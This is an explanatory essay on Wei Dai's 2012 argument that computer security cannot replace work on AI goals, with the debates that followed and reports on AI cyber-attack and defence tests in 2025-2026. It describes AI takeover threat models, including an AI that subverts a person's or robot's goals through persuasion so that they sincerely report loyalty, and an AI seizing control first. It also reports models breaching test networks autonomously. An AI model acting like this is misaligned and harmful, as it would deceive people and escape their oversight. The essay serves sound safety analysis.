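# Wei Dai's "Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?" and computer security as a way to reduce AI risk

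## What Wei Dai argued in 2012

*Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* is a short essay that the computer engineer Wei Dai published in 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of the early arguments about the dangers of advanced AI took place. It asks whether people worried about those dangers should work on computer security instead of the goals of AI systems. Dai had once thought they should. By 2012 he had changed his mind, because he had come to believe that attackers have an economic advantage almost everywhere in security and that nobody can fully define "secure" without a theory of goals.

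"Friendliness" was the site's own term. A Friendly AI would be far more capable than humans and have goals that are good for humanity, while an Unfriendly AI would be equally capable but have goals that conflict with human interests. "Friendly AI" also referred to the theory of how to build the good kind. Much of the worry was about speed. In late 2008, Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a jump they nicknamed "foom". If it could, its makers might get only one try at setting its goals. A small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, planned to form a team and build a Friendly AI itself. Few others were working on the problem. A 2014 copy of Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* notes that most researchers in general AI had not dealt with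 whether such an intelligence explosion would do good or harm.

The opposing view, security first, holds that computer security reduces AI risk more than work on the goals of AI systems does. A LessWrong user defended this view in a 2010 post, arguing that an AI can cause a disaster only by gaining control of resources outside the machine it runs on, so an international effort to harden networks could prevent the disaster. The user thought such an effort would win support more easily because it also stops human attackers, and added that a finished theory of Friendly AI would not keep somebody else from building an Unfriendly one. One reply called the plan impossible because nobody could secure networks against clever humans, let alone against something cleverer. Dai, who had spent years working on security, makes a fuller case for that reply in his essay.

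### From a novel to a cryptography library

In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), Dai recalls that he began to worry about an eventual AI takeover as a first-year computer science student, after reading Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, whose villain, the Blight, is a superhuman intelligence. He thought he was neither clever nor diligent enough for a core field like AI safety, and he expected plenty of better people to enter it. So he took no AI courses and chose applied cryptography, hoping to reduce the risk indirectly by making networks in general more secure.

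Crypto++ came out of that decision. It is a library of encryption code that other programmers can build into their software, and Dai believes it was the first general-purpose, open-source one. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* has him announcing version 1.1 in November 1995. Three years later he proposed b-money, a design for digital money that the Bitcoin white paper went on to cite. (A blockchain investor of the same name is a different person.)

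In February 1998, in a mailing-list thread called "spears versus shields", he also looked for ways in which defence in general might catch up with attack. One was anonymity, since an attacker cannot hit a person he cannot find. Anders Sandberg (1998) objected that some weapons seek out their target, such as a disease engineered to harm one person, and that others destroy the whole neighbourhood. Dai (1998) answered that people should then guard their genomes. Some members of this circle were more hopeful about software. In November 1999, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that attack beat defence in the physical world but that defence seemed to be getting easier in software. In his 2012 essay, Dai took the opposite view of all software outside cryptography.

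### The comment Dai was answering

The essay opens with a long quotation from Nick Szabo, who had studied computer science at the same university as Dai and had arrived at similar ideas about digital money. Szabo wrote the passage as a comment on his own blog, under an essay in which he attacked the idea of a technological singularity.

Szabo expected specialised machines and no general AI. Computers had taken over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and he thought this would continue until vast numbers of narrow programs did nearly all intellectual work. He argued that a general intelligence would lose to them in any market, because a method that exploits the structure of one task can learn it exponentially faster than a method that assumes nothing. People would live off the machines they owned, much as heirs live off shares. Szabo noted that this assumes owners keep control of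 their machines. Some already lose control because of poor security, which he called "the real issue."

Szabo added that the only useful questions to ask are about computer security. Some researchers he knew believed in "virus-safe computing". If defences against malware could become as strong as a good cipher, he argued, "it doesn't matter how smart the software is or what goals it has". Szabo meant this claim to hold for software of any intelligence, so it does not depend on his forecast about specialised machines, and Dai could have accepted it while still taking general AI seriously.

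### Why cryptography favours the defender

Szabo chose a good model. A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. If the cipher has no weakness, an attacker can only try keys one after another. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need about eleven trillion years to try them all.

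In AES, the standard cipher, moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys raises the number of scrambling rounds from ten to fourteen. The defender does roughly 40% more computation, which the user hardly notices, while the attacker has 2¹²⁸ times as many keys to search. A more intelligent attacker has an advantage only if they find a weakness in the cipher, because intelligence does not help with guessing keys.

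Szabo's wording goes too far on that point. He wrote that if one-way functions exist, then no computer, "classical or quantum", can break symmetric ciphers built on them. A one-way function is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, and in 2012 nobody had proved that any exist. A proof would also have shown that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Szabo's claim was conditional, but the usual definition of a one-way function covers only ordinary computers. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, and Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could reverse it. Resistance to quantum computers is therefore a further assumption. "Infeasible" is also weaker than "impossible", and a commenter under Dai's essay pointed out that a better algorithm or a powerful enough computer could reverse such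 a function.

Szabo relied on NP-hardness for public-key cryptography, in which one key encrypts and another decrypts. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, but a cipher needs the cases that its own keys produce to be hard. Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman built a cipher on an NP-hard problem in 1978. Adi Shamir broke it within a few years because its keys were disguised easy cases.

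Dai considered cryptography an unfinished science, even after decades of work by hundreds of researchers. In the discussion under his essay, he noted that cryptographers have competing formal definitions of "secure", and that a scheme can satisfy one of them and still leak information in ways its designer never anticipated. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he adds that security proofs can rest on wrong assumptions or models.

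### The economics of security

Cryptography had given Dai hope that better security could make a difference. But he saw little progress in any other branch of security, physical or virtual, and certainly not enough for humans to defend their property against smarter minds. He briefly gave two examples. Szabo's link for virus-safe computing led to a 2004 report about Windows XP, yet eight years later malware could still easily infect the newest operating systems. Even OpenSSH and OpenSSL, programs meant to protect connections between computers, had contained design and coding flaws that made the systems running them vulnerable.

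OpenSSH and OpenSSL are better evidence because both use strong ciphers, and a strong cipher does not protect a computer from mistakes in the code around it. Dai knew SSH well. In February 2002 he had published an attack on SSH2, the protocol that OpenSSH implements, and his home page lists a maker of SSH software among the companies he is involved with.

He does not explain why the economics work this way, but simple arithmetic gives one reason. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and its defenders find and fix each one with a probability of 99%, independently of the rest. The chance that none remains is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and on average ten remain. An attacker who finds each flaw with a probability of only 10%, also independently, still has about a 63% chance of finding at least one that the defenders missed.

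To get a 90% chance of a program with no flaws, the defenders would have to cut the share of flaws they miss from 1% to 0.01%, and the next version of the program will bring new flaws. By contrast, adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the attacker's work.

The example omits that real attackers often need several flaws in a row, and that a defender can limit the damage from any one of them by keeping programs apart. The result also depends on the program's size. The same defenders, who find 99% of flaws, would remove every flaw from a program with only ten about 90% of the time. The argument is therefore much stronger for large programs than for small ones, and Dai's "every field except cryptography" may be slightly too broad.

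Dai himself also gave a reason to discount his pessimism a little. Three weeks later, in *Cynical explanations of FAI critics (including myself)* (2012), he admitted that he tended to start out too hopeful about a technology and grow more pessimistic as he learned the details, which left him more optimistic about the fields he knew least. He knew security in detail, which may partly explain his pessimism about it, but he also knew cryptography in detail and exempted it from that pessimism.

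### What "secure" means

Dai's other argument would apply even if defence required few resources. He asks what Szabo's phrase "the security of property rights" means.

An Unfriendly AI could send a man in an impregnable fortress a philosophical argument that is wrong but so convincing that he gives up his own goals for the AI's. Nobody would have breached a wall or stolen a key, and he would still give all the orders, so his property would pass a test that looks only at locks and permissions. Yet if he had been told the day before what would happen, he would have said that he was about to lose everything.

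Next the AI does the same to one of his robot servants. The robot begins to serve the AI's interests while it still thinks it is serving its owner's. Questioning the robot about its loyalty would be useless, since it would sincerely say it was loyal to its owner.

A defence against subversion by an AI has to distinguish subverting people from only changing their minds. People sometimes change their goals for good reasons, and a defence that blocked every argument would stop its users from correcting their mistakes. Making this distinction requires specifying what a person's goals were and which ways of changing them are legitimate. The builder of a Friendly AI needs to know much the same thing, and Dai concludes that fully solving security is "not very different from solving Friendliness". He was still discussing the danger of persuasion in June 2026, when Forethought, a research organisation,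 interviewed him on topics that included AI "superpersuasion".

This argument is hard to fault as an account of what complete security would require, but it is weaker as a reason to work on something else. Dai's claim covers security "at a sufficient level of generality", which means protection against every route of attack, including persuasion. Most security work has a narrower aim. For example, "This program cannot read files outside its own folder" is a clear specification that doesn't refer to anyone's goals. An AI that could not get past such barriers would have fewer ways to take over, even if no one had defined subversion.

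The equivalence, if it holds, also means that Friendliness is as hard as complete security. Someone choosing a career can conclude from this that the problem of goals will have to be faced eventually, but can't tell how much risk the next year of work in either field would remove.

Dai could reply that a smarter adversary will choose the weakest point, which in the fortress example is the owner's judgement, so securing everything else achieves little. How much this matters depends on whether AI systems become good at persuasion before they become good at breaking software, and on what people could do with the time that partial security provides. The fortress example rules out security as a complete substitute for work on goals, but it doesn't show that partial security is not worth the effort. In *Cynical explanations of FAI critics*, Dai said he had argued that security work is "of little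 utility". To support that claim, he also needs his economic argument, which depends on empirical conditions that could change.

### Friendly AI as offence

Dai connects the two arguments by remarking that Friendly AI can be seen as an offensive approach to security: "take over the world". A defender has to hold off every attacker indefinitely, whereas a Friendly AI that took control first would prevent an Unfriendly rival from emerging. This also answers the 2010 objection that a theory of Friendly AI does not stop other people from building something worse. A working Friendly AI might stop them, even though the theory alone would not.

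In the discussion under his essay, Dai wrote that such an AI could protect itself physically by taking over the world and moving everyone else into virtual environments. He was unsure whether this move would be harmless, and did not want it if it was not. The AI should also be able to find and fix what he called low-level vulnerabilities, such as bugs in its processor design or network code. High-level vulnerabilities would remain, and he found those hard to tell apart from failures of Friendliness. If somebody could talk the AI out of its goals once it was running the world, it would be as dangerous as an AI that had started with the wrong goals.

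For that reason Dai did not support an early attempt to build a Friendly AI. He thought it highly unlikely that a human team could succeed in time and without unacceptable risk, and he wanted the builders to first raise their own intelligence above the human level by some safer means. In August 2012 he was promoting intelligence amplification and mind uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) as alternatives.

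## The replies of 2012 and a second debate in 2024

Dai ended his essay by asking what Nick Szabo and others who put security first thought of his two reasons. Szabo replied briefly in the comments. He softened his claim that security questions were the only useful ones, and now called computer security and law the two most important things to study in connection with "this alleged threat".

### Law as a defence

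Dai had described Friendly AI as an offensive approach to security. Szabo answered that law is already such an approach, and a far better developed one. He said that millions of very able people had worked on it for more than a thousand years, and that it applies every day to real people with differing values. He thought no philosophy invented from scratch could compete with it.

To explain this, another commenter suggested that Szabo may have thought history produces institutions that no small group could reach by reasoning, so anyone who claims to have done it is probably wrong, however persuasive they sound. The commenter thought a small group might not need to reach the result itself, since it could work out how to start a process that would.

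A lawyer in the thread found Szabo's picture of law misleading. The lawyer argued that law works through individuals such as police officers, who care little about the abstract questions that matter for AI. Law also has "backdoors" in the form of legislators, since the US Congress can pass a statute to cancel almost any rule that judges have developed. Finally, most lawyers never deal with the relevant questions. A contract litigator, for example, may go a whole career without considering which promises courts should enforce.

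A different commenter made the more damaging objection that restraining the weak is easier than restraining the strong. Contracts and property rights do seem to help produce wealth, but the financial industry often outmanoeuvres its regulators even though they keep changing the rules to catch up. Courts also depend on the loyalty of the police and the army. The commenter therefore thought that civilian control of armies was a better comparison than ordinary law. Developed countries have fewer coups than they once did, but the commenter credited changes in ideology and technology more than legal rules.

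The same commenter thought that if people could easily enforce laws on new AI systems, the situation would be manageable even with superhuman systems whose goals were alien to us. But enforcement requires somebody who can stop the AI, and Dai doubted that security could provide that ability, so law doesn't give much independent protection.

Szabo could have made a better argument. Courts can cancel a contract or a will that somebody obtained by fraud or undue influence. Judges therefore have a rough working test for whether one person has talked another out of their property by improper means, and they have refined it case by case without a theory of human goals. This partly answers Dai's example of the man in the fortress. But judges apply the test afterwards, and an AI that could convince the man could presumably convince the judge too.

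### Whether "goals" are too vague to study

Szabo thought that people could usefully study a computer's goals only in actual algorithms, or in clearly defined mathematical classes of them. He suggested that the closest thing to a goal in software engineering is a postcondition, a condition that a program's output must meet. For a program that sorts a list, the postcondition is that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. Szabo imagined a world in which computers always check postconditions and other software ignores the output of any program that has violated one.

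Even a specification for sorting needs careful wording. If a programmer requires the output to be in ascending order but forgets to require that it contain the same items as the input, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Nobody knows how to write the full condition for something like "leaves its owner's judgement intact", which was the difficulty Dai had raised about the fortress.

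Dai objected that people were already trying to design the algorithms Szabo wanted, including practical approximations to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. He asked whether they should avoid the word "goals" until they had finished. Later in the thread he defined an AI as having real-world goals if it tries to model its environment, generally succeeds, and chooses actions for their predicted effects on that environment. This definition doesn't refer to human psychology, so it addresses the objection that "goals" is an anthropomorphic idea.

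The charge of vagueness was harder to answer. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it. One commenter pointed out that nobody had settled whether those outcomes were the AI's sensory inputs, its internal model of the world, or the world itself. The choice matters because an AI that valued only its inputs could achieve its goal by tampering with its sensors.

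Here Dai brought up cryptography's competing definitions of "secure", arguing that having several definitions is different from being vague. He asked why "hopelessly" vague should describe the goals of AI systems but not "cryptographic security" as of 1980. Two years later, in 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published the definition of secure encryption on which modern cryptography builds. When someone objected that the existing definitions of a utility function were still hopelessly vague for the purpose of building a Friendly AI, Dai retreated a little, claiming only that the most promising approach gave fairly clear guidance and that some older ideas were definitely wrong.

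Dai listed three questions from several discussions that Szabo had left unfinished, and Szabo replied to each. Dai first asked how likely it is that somebody will build a general AI before specialised programs have filled all its economic niches. Szabo saw too little evidence to distinguish the chance from an arbitrarily low one. Dai then asked how much hope there is for malware defences as strong as a good cipher. Szabo declined to give a probability, which he thought would be false precision, but said that this was at least a clearly stated goal for which people could gather evidence. Finally, Dai asked whether "goals" are really hopelessly vague. Szabo said that this depended on how formally somebody stated the goal and on whether observations could measure progress towards it.

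Dai explained that he had wanted responses to his arguments and had used the questions only to refer to those arguments. Szabo's answer about malware is the most disappointing of the three. Dai's essay had offered evidence against strong defences, from Windows to OpenSSH, and Szabo neither disputed it nor gave any evidence to the contrary.

### Could a Friendly AI itself be secure?

A commenter called Epiphany argued that Dai's pessimism also applied to his own preferred solution, Friendly AI, because it is also a computer system and by Dai's reasoning somebody will break into it. This objection led Dai to distinguish low-level bugs from high-level failures and to propose that the builders raise their own intelligence first.

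Epiphany did not think this would help, because other people could enhance themselves in the same way and attack the AI with equal ability. Perfect security might also be impossible at any level of intelligence, like perpetual motion. The builders, afraid of spies and kidnappers, might install a back door for their own protection and end up using it all the time. Epiphany suggested giving everyone access to AI, so that nobody would gain much by capturing one.

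The point about rival attackers is a good one, because it means Dai's plan needs a head start as well as intelligence. A Friendly AI that arrives among equally capable rivals has to defend itself as they do. But Epiphany's alternative would also multiply the number of capable attackers, and if Dai was right about the economics of security, each would have a fair chance of finding a flaw the defenders had missed.

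Another commenter suggested that security specialists could build software to confine an AI, which would not be enough on its own but would add a useful layer of defence.

In the most philosophical reply, a commenter asked whose values a defence should protect. It makes sense for someone who cares about whatever they happen to value at the time, and doesn't mind if that changes, to start with security, because secure property and enforceable contracts help them pursue any values. Guarding against changes in values matters only to people who think their values could change and who prefer their present values to their later ones. The commenter knew many people who did not seem to have that preference and liked to keep their options open.

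This explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't answer the fortress example, in which Dai specified that the AI's argument was convincing *and wrong*. Someone who is happy to let their values develop may still object to an AI replacing those values by deception, and deciding what counts as deception would require at least part of the theory that Dai was asking for.

Dai was not urging anyone to build a Friendly AI soon, and when Szabo called the project infeasible, Dai said that he might very well agree.

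### Provably safe infrastructure

The security-first view came back about a decade later in a more ambitious form. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed building powerful AI systems that provably satisfy human-specified requirements. They called this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled general AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) placed the idea in a wider family of approaches that combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks an AI's plans and actions against the model and specification.

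That summer Steve Omohundro and Ben Goldhaber, two of the paper's seventeen authors, proposed fourteen projects in a LessWrong post, *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024). They took seriously a forecast of superhuman AI by 2028 or 2029, and argued that existing infrastructure barely keeps out human attackers and would not withstand attackers with powerful AI. Their remedy was formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. They argued that people could use AI systems that were good at proving theorems to replace the world's insecure software and then its hardware. People would also need to update money, contracts, voting and government, whose rules they could formalise in the same way.

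Dai quoted the passage about money and government alongside his fortress example from 2012. He asked whether Omohundro expected to formalise social systems using what philosophers currently understand about human values, agency and decision-making. Dai did not think this was possible, and he saw philosophy as moving too slowly to solve the problem in time. AI might one day do the philosophy, but he thought that was another hard problem that almost nobody was working on.

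Omohundro answered that in the next few years AI-driven attacks would threaten voting, banking and communications, and only AI-driven defences could match their speed and volume. Those defences would need rules, and attackers would exploit any rules that nobody had proved robust. He agreed that the philosophical questions were important but saw no need to settle them yet. People could begin by formalising mechanisms they already understood, such as prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, and quadratic voting, where casting *n* votes on one issue costs *n*² credits. Simple tamper-proof hardware could then enforce agreements between parties that did not trust each other.

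Dai pointed out that this proposal was much smaller than he had expected. He had read the post as a plan for AI systems, or social mechanisms, that would stay provably safe in a world with superhuman AI. A proof that a prediction market is implemented correctly would not protect anyone from bioweapons designed by AI, or from an AI that talks people out of their goals. He did not see how such a programme could be an alternative to pausing AI development.

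Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage. He argued that without provably unbreakable hardware running provably correct software, nobody could fully trust the social contracts he hoped to build on that technology. He would have welcomed a pause and had signed an open letter calling for one, but he did not think the letter had slowed anything. He thought a pause would at best buy a little time, which people should use to work on provable safety. Another commenter thought he was asking too much of a pause, since even one that only the United States observed would leave fewer people building dangerous systems.

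Dai then suggested discussing the near-term defences, which were at least more concrete. Their exchange ended with him asking whether any experts in formal methods believed people could soon define the relevant classes of AI-driven attack and the properties a defence should have.

Dai's objection succeeds against the strong claim. If the proofs cover only voting machines and bank software, they don't protect against most of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe. The objection is weaker against the near-term projects, which Omohundro could defend on the same grounds as any other partial security measure.

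Others in the discussion doubted that anyone could prove much about AI systems. One standard method replaces each number in a calculation with an interval that is certain to contain it, but these intervals can grow too wide to be useful. Omohundro himself gave a simple example. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, basic interval arithmetic places *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A critic argued that in a large language model the intervals would grow too wide to rule anything out.

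To avoid this problem, Omohundro proposed leaving the neural network unverified. The AI would instead write a simpler program to act for it, along with a proof that the program met the safety requirements, and in dangerous settings people would refuse to run a program without such a proof. The critic thought that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use would make AI systems "cripplingly uncompetitive". This objection is related to Dai's worry about economics, because the people who most need a defence will not use it if it costs too much.

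### When security proofs fail

Dai's more general scepticism came from his experience with provable security in cryptography, where a proof shows that a scheme meets a formal definition of security under stated assumptions. He feared that someone would prove an AI design safe and that either the proof or the definition of "safe" would turn out to be wrong. He said this often happens in cryptography, even after decades of research, and he expected proofs about AI to be much more prone to error. He admitted that his experience was more than ten years old and asked to hear from people with more recent knowledge.

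Cryptography has well-known examples of both errors. In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for RSA encryption. Cryptographers came to believe it had been proven secure against the strongest standard kind of attack, but in 2001 Victor Shoup showed that the argument had a gap. Other researchers soon found a valid proof for OAEP used with RSA.

The other example involves SSH, the protocol in which Dai had found a weakness. Bellare and two colleagues proved in 2002 that certain versions of its encryption were secure. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Kenneth Paterson and Gaven Watson recovered small pieces of encrypted text from OpenSSH by sending it data a little at a time and watching when it reported an error. The earlier proofs did not cover this attack, because their model treated each message as arriving whole.

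Computers can now catch most errors of the OAEP kind. *libshrincs* (2026) is a small program for digital signatures, and large language models under human guidance produced most of its security proofs. Because a computer checks every step, human reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions and assumptions are right. The SSH proofs fell short in this respect, and a proof checker would not have detected the problem.

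### A bet on a lock

The eighth project on Omohundro and Goldhaber's list was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, called the lock project "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet against it.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk from that October, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said that he quite liked formal verification but that many papers substantially over-claimed. In the LessWrong discussion, he argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people around it. As an exercise, he asked readers to specify safety for a biology laboratory in a way that blocked dangerous outcomes without blocking valuable research.

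Goldhaber took the bet, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. They agreed on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if there is no formally verified design for a mechanical lock, if the proof does not show that mechanical picking is impossible, or if fewer than three consistent copies exist.
- If the locks do exist, the bet continues to the end of 2027. Goldhaber wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick one and failed, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if anybody succeeds.
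- If it is unclear whether production happened, or if nobody makes a credible attempt, each of them gives half his stake to a charity.

The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the people trying to pick the lock can study it in advance. A LessWrong moderator agreed to settle disputes.

The two men left the meaning of "pick" partly open. One commenter asked whether it would include using an electronic device shaped like a key, with pressure sensors and cuts of adjustable depth. Another wanted the word defined before the bet began. A third replied that finding a good definition was a large part of the difficulty, and that an arbiter should decide afterwards whether the proof's definition was adequate. Omohundro accepted that any formal security claim holds only against a specified class of attackers. Dai's problem of proving the wrong thing therefore arises even for a front-door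 lock.

At these stakes, Goldhaber breaks even if his chance of winning is one in eleven, or about 9%. He later said his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, because he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. By July 2026 neither man had announced a result in the discussion. The first deadline is the end of December 2026.

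If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody tried to make such a lock, the outcome will be weak evidence about whether one is possible. It will be better evidence about how long the approach would take, since its supporters had more than two years to make a lock, and a lock is a very small part of the infrastructure that Omohundro wanted to rebuild.

### One history, two conclusions

Dai used the history of provable security in both debates, apparently for opposite purposes. In 2012 he used it to argue that a vague idea can become precise, so Szabo had no reason to dismiss the study of goals as hopeless. His point in 2024 was that making an idea precise takes decades and that mistakes continue even then, so proofs of safety would probably come too late.

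The two conclusions are compatible. The 2012 argument relies on the fact that cryptographers eventually found good definitions, and the 2024 argument relies on how long it took them.

The later argument, however, counts against Friendliness as well as provable infrastructure. If defining "secure" took hundreds of people decades, a full theory of human goals would probably take longer, and superhuman AI before 2030 would arrive before either was ready. Dai could consistently accept this, because he already doubted in 2012 that a human team would finish in time.

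Omohundro's best response is that the pace of past progress may be a poor guide to future progress. He expected AI systems to do most of the work, and they have since become very good at writing proofs. It is less clear that they can speed up the search for the right definitions. Cryptographers often improved their definitions after somebody broke a scheme that met them, and a broken cipher is easy to recognise because the attacker can read the message. AI can find such breaks faster. But there is no equally clear sign that a definition of human goals has failed, since a person subverted by an AI would sincerely report that nothing was wrong. Progress on narrow properties like tamper detection could therefore be much faster than Dai's history suggests, but progress on defining human goals could well be slower.

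In November 2025 a LessWrong user asked Dai whether researchers could make AI systems better at philosophy faster than the systems' general abilities grew. Dai worried that this might be infeasible in the time available, or might produce AI that only appeared competent and gave people a false sense of security. He wrote that "pausing/stopping AI should be plan A", with better AI philosophy as part of plan B. He thought people would have to solve the problem eventually, but should wait until humans were much smarter on average and understood far more about how philosophical reasoning works.

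## Whether attackers still have the advantage

Dai's first reason for giving up on security was his judgement that attackers had the advantage. He made that judgement in 2012, before AI systems could break into networks or repair software. Some security researchers already disagreed, and their case begins with the "virus-safe computing" that Szabo had mentioned.

### Limiting what a program can reach

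The 2004 report that Szabo linked to describes Polaris, a prototype that Hewlett-Packard researchers built for Windows XP. On an ordinary computer of that time, any program could do whatever its user could. A virus in a spreadsheet could read the user's email or delete their photographs, although no spreadsheet program needs to do either.

Polaris ran each protected program in its own restricted account, with almost no access to the user's files. When the user opened a document, Polaris treated this as permission for the program to use that one document. It put a copy where the program could reach it, then copied any changes back to the original. A virus could still ruin the spreadsheet it came in, but it could damage little else.

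With this approach, defenders don't have to find nearly all of a program's 1,000 flaws. The spreadsheet program can stay full of flaws, because only the code that enforces the limits has to be correct. Polaris relied on Windows XP to keep the accounts apart, which was a weakness. But the enforcing code can be small. seL4, an operating-system kernel with fewer than 9,000 lines of C, has a computer-checked proof that it meets its specification.

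Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017), in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argued that this was the normal situation. They wrote that most of the techniques for building largely secure systems date from the 1960s and 1970s. Their main example is capability-based security, in which a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable token for it. Such techniques are hard to get adopted because the world has built a multi-trillion-dollar industry on foundations that nobody can secure. They expected that even after a major breach, organisations would put more effort into familiar practices that don't work instead of adopting these techniques, because an emergency seems a bad time to experiment.

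Their remedy was a "genetic takeover", in which a secure system grows inside the old one, works alongside it and eventually replaces it, much as personal computers displaced mainframes. They listed several candidates, including seL4, but admitted that industry had not widely adopted any of them. Phones, which they did not mention, are a partial success. Both major phone systems keep each app's files apart from the others, which was easier to do on a new kind of device with no old programs to support.

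Much of this agrees with Dai, because attackers still have the economic advantage if a defence works but few people will pay for it. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the same diagnosis in 2025, writing that "we know how to build secure products and services" but that commercial incentives to do so are too weak (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But incentives and the price of rebuilding software can change, and Dai gave no sign of expecting them to.

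### AI as an attacker

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through one of these networks, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network was small and weakly defended, and its designers had deliberately left attackers a way in.

Its next network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had stronger controls and no planted route. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported that December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had compromised the network without human help in all 12 and all 11 of their completed runs, respectively. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according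 to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. Thesis9 (2026) adds in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* that a setup error gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. The network was also smaller than most corporate ones and had no real users. The institute still called the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

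The $168 figure also doesn't show by itself that attack is cheaper than defence. The offence-defence balance compares the cost of an attack with the cost of preventing it, and the test measured only the cost of the attack. A human team watching for intruders might have stopped the models, or it might have cost far more than $168 and failed.

Harder targets still exist, but it is difficult to know how long they will stay hard. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in a set of tests on real software and hardware. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a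 doubling time of eight months, or less than threefold growth a year.

Criminals have meanwhile gained more from speed than from new methods. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. None of them exploited new weaknesses, and the agency thought good standard practice could have prevented nearly all of them. The tools were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future ones might not be.

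### AI as a defender

The most public test of defence came in October 2026. PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, had contained two flaws for more than a decade that could let a stranger take control of a server. Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a team called Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the foundation that maintains PHP.

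Emergency patches came out on 21 October. Several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. Many operators took their sites offline, but Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, says they did so as a precaution and that the outages are not evidence of hacking. AI also helped to test the repairs. By the end of the month, Whittaker had written that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks.

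This was a narrow success for defence. AI first made two neglected bugs dangerous, and the outcome depended on who did that work. The case also shows a defensive advantage that Dai's essay leaves out. A small group of maintainers can write one patch for most of the web, and each site then only has to install it.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, had measured AI repair under more controlled conditions. In the August 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source software for flaws without human help. Repair already lagged behind discovery, as the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for those. The average task cost only about $152.

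In April 2026 Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with stronger models by limiting Mythos Preview to selected technology companies and infrastructure providers, in a programme called Project Glasswing (Patricia Miller, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview*). The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a chain of bugs that gave full control of a Linux machine. Developers patched both, but *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that 99% of the model's findings were still unpatched at the time, and that Anthropic had not said how many it had validated.

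Such a head start may last only months. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were six to ten months behind the best models in cyber ability. The gap had narrowed by early 2026, though the institute did not claim that open models would match Mythos Preview as quickly.

### Why patches arrive late

Finding a flaw, patching it and installing the patch take different amounts of time because different people do them under different constraints. Finding flaws is the easiest step to automate. Many copies of a model can search the same code at once, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. To patch the flaw, a maintainer has to confirm the report, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything that relied on the old behaviour. Then thousands of organisations have to install the patch on systems they can't easily stop.

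David Chismon of the NCSC argued in September 2026 that this last kind of work resists automation. Martin (2026) sets out Chismon's reasons in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker usually loses little when an attempt fails, but a bad patch can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Defensive work also often lacks a clear sign of success. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it. Chismon wrote that some company directors see an outage from a botched defence as much like an attack, except that they can reprimand whoever caused it.

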